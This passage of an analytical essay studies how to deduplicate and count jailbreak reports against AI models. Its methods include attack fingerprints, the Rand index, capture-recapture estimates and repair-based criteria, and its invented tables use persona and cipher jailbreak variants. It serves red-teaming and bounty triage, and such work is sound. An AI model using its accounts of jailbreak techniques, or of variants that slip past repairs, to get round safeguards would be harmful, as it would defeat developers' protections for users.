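Under CVE rules, a vulnerability gets one identifier if it exists in both a supported version of a product and one that the supplier no longer supports. By analogy, a flaw that Opus 4.8 inherited from Opus 4.7 should count once. But Chang and colleagues' results suggest that if a new model comes from a new pretraining run, a jailbreak's continued success is weaker evidence that the model inherited the flaw.

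### The fingerprint test

Two attacks that succeed on the same models may exploit the same flaw. We can therefore look for duplicates by comparing the sets of models on which each attack succeeds. This test requires only the models' answers, so it also works on closed models.

Chang and colleagues showed that patterns of jailbreak success contain a lot of information, although they used them to identify models rather than attacks. They compared how often each jailbreak prompt succeeded on models from 75 pretraining runs, and correctly matched every model to the other model from its run. Fifty randomly chosen prompts were enough 98% of the time.

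The main weakness of the test is that strong attacks succeed on nearly every model, so unrelated ones can look the same. Suppose two unrelated attacks each work on 98% of models, independently of each other. If we try them on ten models, they will succeed and fail on exactly the same models 67% of the time. If each works on half of all models, that falls to about 0.1%. Very weak attacks have the same problem because they fail on nearly every model.

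Differences between models add to the problem, since an easily jailbroken model will be in almost every fingerprint. In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) mapped prompts by how indirect they were and how much authority the user claimed. The share of filled regions with unsafe answers was 94% for Llama 3 8B, 64% for GPT-OSS-20B and zero for GPT-5 Mini. GPT-OSS-20B would be more useful for telling such attacks apart than the other two, which would not help much because their results hardly vary.

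Comparing success rates instead of sets can help. In this invented example, four of the six reports have the following success rates, in percent, on four models.

| Report | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (persona) | 90 | 75 | 45 | 30 |
| R2 (persona, translated) | 70 | 55 | 25 | 10 |
| R3 (cipher) | 90 | 45 | 75 | 30 |
| R4 (different cipher) | 70 | 25 | 55 | 10 |

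With a success threshold of 50%, R1 matches R2 and R3 matches R4. Lowering the threshold to 40% makes R1 match R3 instead, because both then work on A, B and C. R2 and R4 no longer match any of the others.

We can avoid the threshold by subtracting each attack's average and each model's average from each result, then adding back the overall average of 50. For R1 on model B, this gives 75 − 60 − 50 + 50 = 15. Both personas then score 15 on B and −15 on C, while both ciphers score −15 on B and 15 on C. All the other results are zero. Chang and colleagues made a similar adjustment for the strength of each jailbreak template and the difficulty of each request. It widened the gap between models from the same run and models from different runs from 0.210 to 0.525. No adjustment helps with attacks that always succeed on every model, so those have to be tested on tougher models or with harder requests.

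Two attacks that work on exactly the same models may still exploit different flaws. Two unrelated bugs in one software library affect exactly the same products, and two separate weaknesses in a base model could similarly pass to every model built on it. Testing more models from that family would only repeat the same evidence, so the models should come from different pretraining runs and, ideally, different developers. If both attacks still work on the same models, a developer should check whether one fix stops both.

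The test can also make one flaw look like two. R3 and R4 might exploit the same gap in safety training, yet have different fingerprints because some models can read only one of the ciphers. Testers can check for this by asking each model to decode a harmless message in each cipher and leaving out any model that can't decode both.

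## How the count changes with the criterion, and which errors matter to whom

The five criteria sort the six sample reports into as many as five groups and as few as one.

| Criterion | Groups | Flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | {R1, R6}, {R2}, {R3}, {R4}, {R5} | 5 |
| Technique | {R1, R2}, {R3, R4}, {R5}, {R6} | 4 |
| Repair | {R1, R2, R6}, {R3, R4}, {R5} | 3 |
| Internal cause | {R1, R2, R3, R4, R5, R6} | 1 |
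| Gain to the attacker | {R1, R2, R3, R4, R5, R6} | 1 |

The table is only an illustration, because nobody has run these six reports on a model. Each of the first four counts also depends on a choice that could have been made differently. The later evidence for separate internal routes would raise the internal count to at least two.

### How closely two groupings agree

Two criteria can give the same count but group the jailbreaks differently. With a looser similarity threshold of 0.65, the wording criterion finds four flaws, as the technique criterion does, but it groups R6 with R1 and leaves R2 on its own. The technique criterion groups R2 with R1 and leaves R6 on its own.

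Statisticians can compare two groupings with the Rand index, which is the share of pairs that both groupings match or both keep apart. Six reports make 15 pairs, and the wording and technique groupings in the table agree on 12 of them, or 80%. All 12 are pairs that both groupings keep apart, and the two groupings have no match in common. Wording matches only R1 with R6, while technique matches R1 with R2 and R3 with R4.

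The adjusted Rand index allows for agreement by chance:

ARI = (S − E) / (M − E)

*S* is the number of pairs that both groupings match. If one grouping matches *a* pairs and the other matches *b*, *M* is their average, (*a* + *b*)/2. *E* is *ab*/15, the value of *S* we would expect from shuffling the reports at random among groups of the same sizes. Identical groupings score 1, and chance agreement scores about 0.

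Grouping by technique matches two pairs, and grouping by repair matches four, including both of those. So S is 2, E is 8/15 or 0.53, and M is 3, which gives a score of (2 − 0.53)/(3 − 0.53), or 0.59. For wording and repair, S is 1, E is 4/15 and M is 2.5, which gives 0.33. Putting all the reports in one group matches all 15 pairs, so when that grouping is compared with repair, S and E are both 4 and the score is 0. Wording and technique score −0.10, slightly worse than chance.

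| Grouping compared with repair | Matches that repair rejects | Repair's matches that it misses | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Technique | 0 | 2 | 0.59 |
| One single group | 11 | 0 | 0 |

The score doesn't show the direction of the errors. Suppose the internal criterion found two routes and produced the groups {R1, R2, R5, R6} and {R3, R4}. It would score 0.59 against repair, the same as technique. But it would make three matches that repair rejects, while technique misses two that repair makes. If the repair grouping is right, the internal criterion would be over-merging, while technique over-splits.

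### Estimating the flaws nobody has reported

The choice of criterion matters even more to anyone estimating how many flaws remain undiscovered. Ecologists have a similar problem with animals, and often solve it by capture-recapture. They catch and mark n₁ animals, release them, and later catch n₂, of which m have marks. If the marked share of the second catch equals the marked share of the whole population N, then m/n₂ = n₁/N, so

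N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Two teams looking for flaws can take the place of the two catches. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and three appear on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 3 = 100. The teams have found 32 different flaws between them, so an estimated 68 remain to be found.

Now suppose a reviewer sorts the same reports more coarsely. The first team has eight flaws, the second has six, and they share four. The estimated total is 8 × 6 / 4 = 12, and the teams have already found ten. A developer might reasonably stop testing with two flaws left, but not with 68.

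When the overlap is small, a single matching decision can change the estimate a lot. If the reviewer using the fine criterion misses one of the three matches, the estimate rises from 100 to 150, and one mistaken extra match lowers it to 75.

Ecologists have measured the effect of such mistakes. In *Identification errors in camera-trap studies result in systematic population overestimation*, observers sorted photographs of 16 animals by individual. They split one animal into two more often than they combined two into one, which inflated population estimates by an average of 33% for experts and 37% for non-experts. In a simulation based on a large field study, a 10% rate of splitting errors produced an average overestimate of 25%.

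*First core microsatellite panel identification in Apennine brown bears (Ursus arctos marsicanus)* warns that a DNA test that examines too few genetic markers can't tell some bears apart, which makes the estimated number of bears too low. Laboratory errors can make two samples from one bear look different, which makes the estimate too high.

### Assumptions that jailbreak reports break

Capture-recapture was first applied to software inspections in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004). Besides correct matching, the simple formula assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, that the teams work independently, and that no flaw appears or disappears between the two searches.

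Flaws are rarely equally easy to find. In the cxxfilt experiment, Klees and colleagues found that every fuzzing run found the same three bugs, each of which caused more than 10,000 crashes. Another bug caused only two crashes in all the runs combined, and no single run found all nine bugs. If two teams both find the easy flaws, their findings will overlap heavily, and the capture-recapture estimate will be too low. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also report that the method underestimates the remaining faults because software doesn't fully meet its assumptions. They propose correcting the estimate with a factor based on experience.

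Independent discovery has become harder to assume. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data transfer tool curl, attributes duplicate reports to more than one person running the same tools in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026). Sprague (2026), in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable*, argues that people who use the same AI models to look for bugs also have the same blind spots. Sprague runs the bug bounty company HackerOne and so has a commercial interest in human bug hunters, but the point is sound. If two teams use the same model to write jailbreaks, a large overlap between their findings may show only that the model keeps producing the same techniques.

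Bounties can cause the opposite error. People have little reason to submit a jailbreak they know someone else has already reported. The overlap is then too small, which makes the estimate too high. These biases won't necessarily cancel out, so a capture-recapture estimate from bounty reports deserves little trust, even if the reviewers match every report correctly.

### Testing as species discovery

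Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied a wider range of ecological methods to fuzzing. Each test input is like a captured animal, and its species is whatever the tester wants to count, such as the bug it triggers or its path through the program. One of these methods, the Good–Turing estimate, gives the probability that the next input will belong to a new species:

U = f₁ / n

Here n is the number of inputs so far, and f₁ is the number of species that have appeared exactly once. If 200 jailbreak reports contain ten flaws that were reported only once, there is about a 5% chance that the next report will reveal a new flaw. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that even when testing has found no errors, the method gives an upper bound on the chance that the next input will expose one.

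The estimated chance that the next crash will reveal something new depends heavily on the definition of a species. AFL classed all 57,142 cxxfilt crashes as unique, so an estimate based on its classification would be 100%. But each of the nine bugs caused at least two crashes, so an estimate based on bugs is close to zero. The comparison is only illustrative, because AFL saves the crashes it considers new, so its collection is not a random sample.

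Böhme states that the statistical guarantees hold only if testers identify species correctly, and gives an example from ecology. When researchers showed experts two pictures of bumblebees and asked whether they were the same species, the experts were right only 60% of the time. Reviewers who compare jailbreaks don't even have an agreed set of species.

The method also assumes that the chance of finding each species stays roughly constant, but many fuzzers learn from earlier results. Böhme tested it with AFL, one such fuzzer, on six programs for a combined 8.2 months and found its estimates reasonably accurate. But they can be badly wrong just before a breakthrough. In one run, AFL seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000 paths when it suddenly found many more. The first successful cipher could cause a similar jump in a list of jailbreaks that had contained only personas.

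*Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) argues that a developer deciding whether to release software shouldn't count defects. Ten defects in an obscure menu affect fewer people than one on the sign-in screen. The paper applies the same formula to reports from ordinary users, so the result estimates the share of users who will encounter an undiscovered defect.

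The estimate they call an upper bound is one only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, the mean estimate was 29.3% and the true figure 27.7%, but the estimate was below the true figure in almost half of the samples. Jailbreaks raise a further difficulty because attackers look for flaws that ordinary users would never encounter.

Replacing the count with a probability doesn't avoid deduplication either, since someone still has to decide which reports describe the same flaw. It also requires keeping the duplicates, because the formula always gives 100% for a list with one entry per flaw.

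### What duplicates reveal

Duplicates also show how easily other people can find a flaw. Governments care about this when they decide whether to keep a software vulnerability secret for their own use or tell the supplier. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) studied more than 2,600 vulnerabilities in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. They found that 12.7% had been reported by at least two independent parties, compared with earlier estimates of 1% to 9%.

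In their first version, Herr and colleagues relied on the "duplicate" labels in Chrome's bug database, but some of those labels marked repeat reports from the same person or from Google's own automated testing. After they removed the false duplicates and added newly accessible records, the rediscovery rates for Chrome and Firefox each fell by about three percentage points. Chrome's rate fell to 10.8%, or 195 rediscovered vulnerabilities out of 1,798.

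*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) uses the probability of rediscovery to measure how hard a vulnerability is to find. A jailbreak program could do the same, but over-splitting would hide some rediscoveries. If five people independently find the same persona and the program records five flaws, each flaw will seem hard to find because only one person reported it.

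The Linux kernel's developers have changed their reporting rules because of rediscovery. Rudra (2026) reports in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* that AI now finds the same bugs so quickly that keeping them secret only delays the fix. The developers therefore handle AI-found bugs publicly from the start. Publishing a working jailbreak may be riskier, since a developer can't always fix it quickly, but frequent duplicates are still a good reason to hurry.

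### Who pays for each error

Over-splitting and over-merging have different costs for different users.

| User | Cost of over-splitting | Cost of over-merging |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty program | It pays several times for one flaw | It refuses to pay for new flaws, which discourages reporting |
| Developer | It investigates flaws it has already fixed | It believes an open flaw is closed |
| Benchmark | It overstates the range of attacks it covers | It drops attacks that test for other flaws |
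| Forecaster | The estimate of undiscovered flaws is too high | The estimate is too low |

The best evidence on the burden of duplicates comes from a forum on AI and vulnerability discovery that the CVE Program (2026) held on July 30, for which more than 700 people registered. Some participants reported receiving at least ten times as many vulnerability reports as before. They often described sorting and checking these reports, including removing duplicates, as the biggest burden. Ken Williams of Broadcom said that organisations find a vulnerability themselves and then receive the same finding from outsiders months later.

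These are the impressions of people who chose to attend the forum, many of whom handle reports for a living. They were discussing ordinary software, not jailbreaks, and the forum's notes don't include the share of reports that were duplicates.

Even accurate reports take a long time to check. Stenberg ended curl's bounty in February 2026 after a flood of AI-written reports, many describing flaws that didn't exist. By October the reports were much better, but each still took hours or days to assess. A bounty that pays for rewordings would encourage people to send more of them.

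AI may also reduce this work. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) found that seven of ten defects produced several call stacks, so simply comparing stacks would have counted each of those seven more than once. Three AI judges still recognised all the duplicates in the test, and they rejected nearly all the false explanations of crashes that the researchers gave them. Jailbreaks would probably be harder to judge, because a prompt, unlike a crash, shows little about what went wrong.

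The harm from over-merging is harder to see, because people who stop reporting after a program wrongly rejects their findings leave no record. *MobileCybench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents find vulnerabilities in mobile apps, points out that maintainers receive private reports that outsiders can't see. Someone whose report is marked a duplicate therefore can't easily tell whether another person reported the same vulnerability first or the program's criterion is too broad.

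For a developer, over-merging is usually the more dangerous error. *FirmReBugger* (2026), a benchmark for fuzzers that test the software built into devices, describes two distinct bugs that a common sorting method would merge, so testers would miss one. Merging variants of a jailbreak can cause the same problem. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends that developers measure union coverage, the share of requests on which at least one variant of an attack succeeds.

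Suppose one variant succeeds on requests 1 to 40 out of 100, and another on requests 31 to 70. Each succeeds on 40% of the requests, but together they cover 70%. A developer who merges the two reports and keeps only the first variant as a test case could block it on all 40 requests and still leave the second working on 30 others. This can happen even if the variants exploit the same flaw, since the persona a jailbreak uses can suit some topics better than others.

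Benchmarks can partly correct for over-splitting by discounting similar attacks. Timm and colleagues multiply their estimated cost of finding a jailbreak by a redundancy factor, which is the effective number of jailbreaks ignoring similarity divided by the effective number allowing for it. For R1, R3 and R6 with equal weights, these numbers are 3 and 1.8, so the factor is 1.67 and an estimate of $300 would become $500. The correction assumes that jailbreaks with similar techniques tend to exploit the same flaws, and it is less reliable where they don't.

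*MobileCybench* reports different units separately. AI agents found 19 of the 24 vulnerabilities on its reference list. It separately reports 23 findings, excluding duplicates, that were new to the public record, and says maintainers had validated 12 of them. A jailbreak benchmark could similarly publish separate counts of prompts, techniques and repairs, so that readers don't mistake one for another.

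### Does the right criterion depend on the purpose?

Because the errors affect users so differently, it is partly reasonable for each user to choose the criterion that suits them. Benchmark designers may want many techniques even if one repair stops them all, because next year's model may have different flaws. Someone deciding which report to read first needs to know what attackers gain, and can decide later whether two reports describe the same vulnerability.

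But some of these disagreements concern how much risk to accept, and the users could still agree on what a flaw is. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a probability p that two reports exploit the same flaw. Let A be the cost of merging them wrongly and B the cost of separating them wrongly. The expected cost is (1 − p)A for merging and pB for separating, so merging is cheaper when

p > A / (A + B)

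A bounty program and a developer can agree on the probability p that two reports exploit the same flaw and still have reason to treat the reports differently. If the program loses $1,000 whether it wrongly merges the reports or wrongly separates them, it should merge them when p is above 0.5. If the developer would lose $19,000 by leaving a flaw open and $1,000 by investigating a duplicate, it should merge them only when p is above 0.95. At p = 0.8, the program should therefore reject the second report as a duplicate, while the developer should keep investigating it.

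Someone's purpose can therefore determine how much evidence they need without changing what the evidence is about. If the purpose changed that too, a bounty program could never be wrong to call a jailbreak a duplicate, because it could always say that its purpose required a broader criterion.

### Should the repair test settle disputes?

In software, the repair test usually decides whether two bugs count as the same. Klees and colleagues used it to judge every other method of counting crashes, and CVE uses it to decide how many identifiers to assign. The test is also attractive for jailbreaks, because a reporter and a developer who disagree about causes can still both see whether a jailbreak works after a repair. Most of the harms in the table also concern repairs, since over-merging hurts a developer when one fix doesn't close both flaws.

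The strongest argument against counting vulnerabilities by repair is that nobody can inspect a retrained model to see how many mistakes the retraining corrected. Klees and colleagues could do this for cxxfilt by reading each change to the code. For a model, "one repair" may mean little more than one round of training.

The developer also chooses the repair and pays the bounty in a dispute. A broad repair that stops ten jailbreaks would let it pay one bounty instead of ten. As repair methods improve, two jailbreaks that need separate repairs today may need only one next year, even if the model hasn't changed.

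A program could resolve much of this by specifying the repair in advance, including a standard classifier, the number of training examples, the permitted rise in false refusals, and the comparison with a repair built from plain harmful requests. An outside body could then run the published test whenever a reporter appealed. The results would depend on the chosen classifier, but they would be predictable, and the developer couldn't change the repair to avoid paying. This is enough to settle a payment dispute, but it would not justify a public claim that a model has exactly 11 flaws, because a different standard repair might give 6 or 20.

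Appeals needn't take long. At the CVE forum, Chris Nims of the bank Capital One said that engineers can spend more time debating whether a vulnerability is exploitable than it would take to fix it. Since some repairs to small models take about a minute to train, running the test may often be quicker than arguing about whether two jailbreaks are the same.

Some results will still be unclear. CVE gives such cases one identifier by default and can split it later. That is reasonable for a catalogue, but risky for a developer that stops investigating whatever it has merged. A bounty program can pay once for the two reports and still test both jailbreaks against every new version of the model.
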